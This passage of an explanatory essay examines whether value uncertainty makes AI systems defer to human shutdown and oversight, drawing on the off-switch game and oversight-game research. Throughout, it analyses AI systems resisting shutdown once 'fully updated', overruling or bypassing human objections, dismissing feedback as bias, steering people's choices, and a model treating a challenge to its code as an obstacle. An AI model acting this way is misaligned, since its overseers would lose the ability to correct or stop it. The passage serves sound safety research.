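Without the last option, the AI accepts shutdown even though people are less capable than it is, but with that option it resists. Once it has learned everything it can from people, it is "fully updated" and has no further reason to defer. An AI that foresees this has a reason to resist shutdown even while it still has more to learn from them.

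Making an AI believe that it can never find out what people want is not enough to make it defer to them. The AI accepts shutdown only because it expects people to pursue the right outcome, and if their actions depend on which outcome is right, it can learn from those actions. If no behaviour could settle the question, as with the rational and anti-rational accounts of a person, the AI would average over the possibilities. For example, if it permanently assigned 70% probability to one reward function and 30% to another, it would act exactly as if its fixed goal were 0.7 times the first plus 0.3 times the second.

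The AI would also resist changes to the rule it uses to learn about people, for the same reason it would resist changes to a fixed goal. According to Arbital, designers need an AI that expects its own reasoning about values to go wrong even after accounting for people's objections. Nobody knew how to build one when the entry was written. The closest comparison in the entry is a puzzle in which Death, an excellent predictor, tells a man in Damascus that he will die whether he stays or flees to Aleppo, because either choice will turn out to be wrong.

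### Whether a fully informed AI should still defer

Defenders of value uncertainty reply that if the AI really has learned what people want, it will refuse shutdown only when shutdown would be a mistake by their own standards, so its refusal does them no harm. On this view, trouble arises only if the AI is confident and wrong, which could happen because its prior gave no probability to the truth, or because competition led developers to select models for effective action over accurate belief. Fully updated deference would then be a mixture of those two problems rather than a separate one.

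The reply is sound but incomplete, since developers wanted an off switch precisely because they couldn't be sure of the prior. A prior that gives some probability to every computable account of human values would include the truth if any such account is true, but reasoning with one may take far too much computation. Christiano (2017), in *Corrigibility*, warns that even if an AI infers a person's values only slightly differently from how she would see them on reflection, the two can become adversaries.

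A more modest defence, which may work for a while, is that developers may not need an account of human values that stays right however much an AI learns. They might always have one that is good enough for current systems, but only if research on how people think keeps up with AI. Realistic uncertainty about human values is also unlikely to leave an AI uncertain whether people object to being killed.

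Russell and Yudkowsky argued about the problem in Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022). The essay's example is an AI that considers only a few absurd hypotheses, such as that people want the universe filled with paperclips of some colour. Russell objected that nobody would choose such a prior. If the AI's final estimate were close enough to give people 99.9% of what they could have had, they would probably still be far better off than without the AI. Russell also pointed out that "keep observing" is an action. It might use scarce resources or block a railway line, and an AI that isn't sure people would allow that has a reason to ask.

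Yudkowsky replied that an AI stops investigating when further evidence isn't worth the effort of gathering it, which can happen long before the AI is certain. He expected any learning rule that people could currently state to end up far from human values. An AI with a perfect rule would not need correction, but an AI would refuse correction even if its rule were flawed, so nobody could fix the rule afterwards.

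Astral Codex Ten concludes that the dispute depends on whether an AI's model of what humans want could be wrong in a way that nothing can correct. The proofs about unidentifiable values show that this can happen, and Hong and colleagues' experiments suggest that in simple tasks it often doesn't. Russell's 99.9% is also a demanding standard, because it measures the error by its results. Gao and colleagues found that a score can track quality well at first and then diverge from it under heavy optimisation.

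### Listening without deferring

Neth gives a separate reason to doubt that uncertainty guarantees deference. Suppose the assistant thinks the hotel is worth between −10 and 90 to its user. Booking without asking has an expected value of 40, and asking first has an expected value of 40.5, so it should ask. But the assistant may mishear her answer, or she may lie or deceive herself about what she wants. If her answer is misleading more than about 1.2% of the time, the assistant would expect to do better by booking without asking.

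The assistant would still lose nothing by hearing her answer if it were free to ignore it. Deferring means giving up that choice. In the example with a 2% chance of a mistaken value model, suppose the person errs 20% of the time and objects to the action. The AI calculates that the action is still worth 1.7 points on average, because she is more likely to be wrong than it is, so it goes ahead. If she errs only 10% of the time, the same objection lowers its estimate to about −7 points, and it stops.

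Overruling the human may be reasonable if the AI's prior is reasonable. But designers adopted value uncertainty because they couldn't write down the right reward function, and Neth sees no reason to think the right prior is easier to write down. One failure might do permanent damage, for example if an AI goes ahead with a climate project that turns the sky orange because it is confident that people won't mind.

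An AI might also decline to listen at all. I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free information never hurts an agent that maximises expected utility and is certain it will update its beliefs by Bayes' rule. But an agent that gives extra weight to the worst case may avoid evidence because the evidence could mislead it. An agent that knows its updating might malfunction can also have reason to refuse free information, and exact updating is too hard to compute in general. Someone might design an AI like this, but Neth acknowledges that nothing in current architectures obviously corresponds to such decision rules. Neth also cites Carey (2018) for the point that deference can fail when the AI's model is misspecified.

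### When each side knows something the other doesn't

In the original game, the person knows everything relevant. Garber and colleagues give both sides private information. In their example, a user wants to delete some files. Only she knows whether her operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, and only the AI knows whether the code it has written is the old or the new type. All four combinations are equally likely.

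| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always asks, the user's best policy is to refuse on version 1.0 and approve on version 2.0, which is worth 1 on average. If the AI instead runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, the result is worth 1.75. So even an AI that serves a perfectly rational user should sometimes bypass her.

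Garber and colleagues also prove that an AI can always defer without loss to a person who knows everything it knows, and that it never needs to defer to a person who knows nothing it doesn't. Between these extremes, giving the person better information can lead the AI to defer less. In a variant with three versions, the AI should always ask if the user sees only the first digit of the version number, for an average of 1. If she sees the whole number, it should run one type of code without asking, for an average of 1.33. How often an AI asks is therefore a poor measure of how useful its overseer is.

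Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, builds the asymmetry of feedback into the rules of the game. A warehouse robot proposes to grab an item at high speed. Its sensors show that a shelf bracket is about to give way, but its operator can't see this. To her, the grab is worth −840 on average if the bracket is faulty and +430 if it is sound, and she puts the chance of a fault at 30%. She therefore estimates that going ahead is worth 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49, and would approve. The robot predicts this, so it goes ahead without asking and probably topples the stack. If both understood a question from the robot as a warning, she would stop it.

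The robot observes what happens after each grab but not how the operator values it. She learns about the robot's proposals from the results. The robot learns about her values mainly when she overrides it, and she can do that only if it asks. As long as she keeps trusting it, its initial belief about her values does not change.

Asking loses 100 points in this example, even when the robot and the operator both understand a question as a warning. In a single round, asking is therefore worthwhile only if the chance that the operator would want to stop a faulty grab exceeds 100/840, or about 12%. A robot that started with an estimate of 10% and applied this rule every day would never ask, so it would never discover its mistake. Asking might be worthwhile just to learn, but Tong leaves the best policy over many rounds as an open problem.

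Overman and Bayati (2025), in *The Oversight Game*, reach a more hopeful result. At each step, an AI chooses whether to act or ask, and a person chooses whether to trust or oversee it. Under their assumptions, if the AI gains by acting instead of asking, the person doesn't lose. The simplest way to meet these assumptions is to give both the same reward, which assumes that the AI already has the right values. If each side's reward can differ from a shared one by up to κ per step, the guarantee only limits the person's loss to 4κ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount rate. With κ at 0.1 and γ at 0.99, that limit is 40 points.

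One test added this game to an AI whose fixed route crossed lava. The AI learned to ask near the lava, the person learned to oversee there, and violations fell from about 15% to zero. At the end, both still intervened 28.2% of the time. Asking remained useful because the AI couldn't change its faulty route. It learned where to ask because people had specified which moves were unsafe.

### Errors that learning does not remove

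For an AI to have a lasting reason to defer because oversight is informative, four things would have to be true:

1. Its value model keeps some chance of being wrong, however much it learns.
2. People's approvals and objections depend on whether it is wrong.
3. It can't get the same information more cheaply.
4. It gives their approvals and objections weight when it chooses.

Changes in people's values help to meet the first condition. If there is a 1% chance each month that the owner starts to mind early calls, an assistant that knew her wishes perfectly a year ago and has learned nothing since has an 11% chance of being out of date. New options have the same effect, because nobody has yet said what they think of them. But, as Neth notes, a proposal can change someone's preferences, and an AI may have an incentive to make those preferences easier to satisfy.

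Imperfect feedback is another lasting source of error. Demski's *Learning Normativity* compares learning what people approve of to learning a language. Native speakers can usually tell correct usage from mistakes, but they sometimes misjudge, and no list of rules covers every case. Demski therefore wants an AI to treat every rating, rule and example as evidence that might be wrong, and to stay uncertain about how it should learn as well as about what it has learned. It should be able to discover that someone's feedback gets worse just before lunch, or that "weird" sometimes means "unusual" and sometimes "bad". Demski's *Four Motivations for Learning Normativity* adds that people's systematic biases make such reinterpretation necessary.

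An AI that can reinterpret human feedback never finishes learning about people, but it can also dismiss a genuine objection as a lapse in judgment before lunch. Similarly, the assistant could attribute its owner's refusals of a taxi to a bias. Demski recognises this danger and stresses that such a system has to start out benign.

An AI can also stop believing that its value model might be wrong while there is still a real chance that it is. Suppose it starts with a 2% chance that the model is wrong, and expects humans to object to 10% of its decisions if so. After 50 decisions without an objection, its estimate falls to about 0.01%. That estimate is reasonable for decisions like those 50, but relying on it for a different kind of decision is dangerous.

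Developers could try to make the AI's doubt permanent. Gillen (2025), in *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss*, grants that it is easy to construct a toy prior that never updates certain abstract beliefs. But doing this in a realistic general reasoner, which has to become confident about most other things, would be an impressive achievement.

In the comments, a critic replied that a good Bayesian never stops being correctable. If people object in a way the AI gave a one-in-a-billion chance, it should look for a hypothesis it had missed, such as that their values have changed. The arithmetic supports this. After the objection, an AI that had million-to-one confidence in its value model would favour, by about a thousand to one, an alternative under which the objection was certain. But it must first think of that alternative and rule out other explanations, such as human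 confusion.

The critic also expected that a very capable AI would eventually treat people's corrections as ordinary data and stop deferring to them, but found this acceptable because by then the AI would judge human values at least as well as people do. Gillen was more worried about flaws in the AI's goals or learning rules that it would choose to keep. They largely agree that this kind of deference will end, but disagree about whether the AI will be right when it does.

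### Objections that depend on the error

People's objections are useful only if people can recognise the mistake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example that it would be irresponsible for an autonomous car driving a toddler to preschool to offer the child an off switch. As AI systems make more complicated plans, adults may come to understand the effects of those plans as poorly as a toddler would. They will still know more than anyone about some things, such as whether they mind being woken at 5:30. An AI could therefore explain a plan's likely results to people and then defer to them on what they want, although it could also use the explanation to steer their choice.

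Several people can also be more reliable than one. With the 2% chance of a mistaken value model and reviewers who each err 20% of the time, deferring to one reviewer has an expected value of 7.4 points, less than the 7.8 from acting without review. If the AI asks two reviewers and stops only when both object, the expected value rises to 8.7. This assumes that the reviewers' errors are independent, but two reviewers who both enjoy flattery will probably miss the same flattering mistake.

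### Cheaper sources than asking

A person's actual answers keep some value as feedback even when an AI can predict them so well that asking may seem unnecessary. The AI's predictions come from its value model and have the same errors. If it predicts her answers correctly 98% of the time, her actual answers would be most informative in the other 2% of cases, which it can't identify in advance.

That value may be small, and an AI can get it without giving people a veto. An assistant could ask about one early call in 50 to check that its model is still accurate, and act without asking the rest of the time. It could also ask every time and keep the final decision for itself. If Good's assumptions hold, it expects to do at least as well by hearing a free answer and then choosing as by promising to obey. An AI's need for information is therefore a stronger reason to consult people than to let them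 stop it.

### When a person's decision settles the question

A person's judgements are evidence about what is good for her, but some of them may also partly determine it. If she is choosing between two jobs that suit her equally well, there may be no fact about which she prefers until she decides. People also care about making certain choices themselves. An assistant would wrong a couple if it registered their baby's name without asking them, even if it had correctly predicted which of two names they would choose.

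This gives the assistant a reason to defer even when it knows the owner's wishes perfectly. Suppose an action is worth 10 to the owner, and having the final say is worth another 1. If the assistant acts without asking, she gets 10. If it asks and she never errs, she gets 11. Asking remains better as long as her error rate is below 10%.

But the advantage no longer comes from information, so it doesn't show that oversight stays *informative*. The assistant also has to know how much she values the final say, and it could get that wrong too. Her decision may settle even less in matters that affect other people. Demski holds that correct behaviour, like correct grammar, isn't quite whatever people judge it to be. If so, some of their judgements will be mistaken, and an AI could in principle know better.

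### Whether a nearly deferential AI corrects itself

None of this matters if an AI gives people's objections no weight. Claude Mythos 5 treated a public challenge to its code as an obstacle, even though it could often correctly say, when asked, that an attack would harm someone. The remaining questions are whether developers can make an AI care enough about people's objections and whether it will keep caring.

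Christiano proposes an AI that acts on its overseer's short-term wishes. Such an AI would turn off when she presses the shutdown button because she wants it to, even if it learns nothing new from the press. It can predict this wish without an accurate model of her other values. He argues that an AI that is roughly right about her wishes will also know that she wants it to become more accurate, so it will help her improve it. Christiano calls this a broad "basin of attraction", meaning that an AI that starts anywhere near the right behaviour will move towards it.

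This reason to defer doesn't weaken as the AI learns, unlike the gain from deferring in the off-switch game. But it still depends on the values the AI actually acts on, so training has to produce the preference, and the preference has to survive whatever the AI later learns about itself.

Gillen doubts that human oversight will stay informative, and compares developers to shipbuilders who can test only on a lake. Once they have fixed the leaks they find there, the tests stop revealing problems, but the ship still has to last ten years at sea. An AI that has run ten large research projects, improved its own design and thought hard about its motives will be in conditions that no early test reproduced. It might discover that it had sought approval only from an imagined overseer, who was easy to fool. The AI can't warn its developers about such a flaw in advance, because it too is guessing about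 its future self.

One commenter asked why an AI couldn't notice a flaw as it began to appear and report it while it still wanted to. People who lose their religious faith often do so in stages, over years. Gillen agreed that this could sometimes happen, but expected many changes to be too fast or too messy to catch. Gillen also accepted that more testing improves the odds, but expected the benefit to level off once developers have fixed the visible faults.

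Both sides can cite Kutasov and colleagues' experiments with Claude. Training on ethical advice carried over to unfamiliar situations, but training on test-like cases improved behavior only on the test. The experiments used a model that had not redesigned itself or spent years on research, so they can't show which pattern would continue under the conditions that worry Gillen most.
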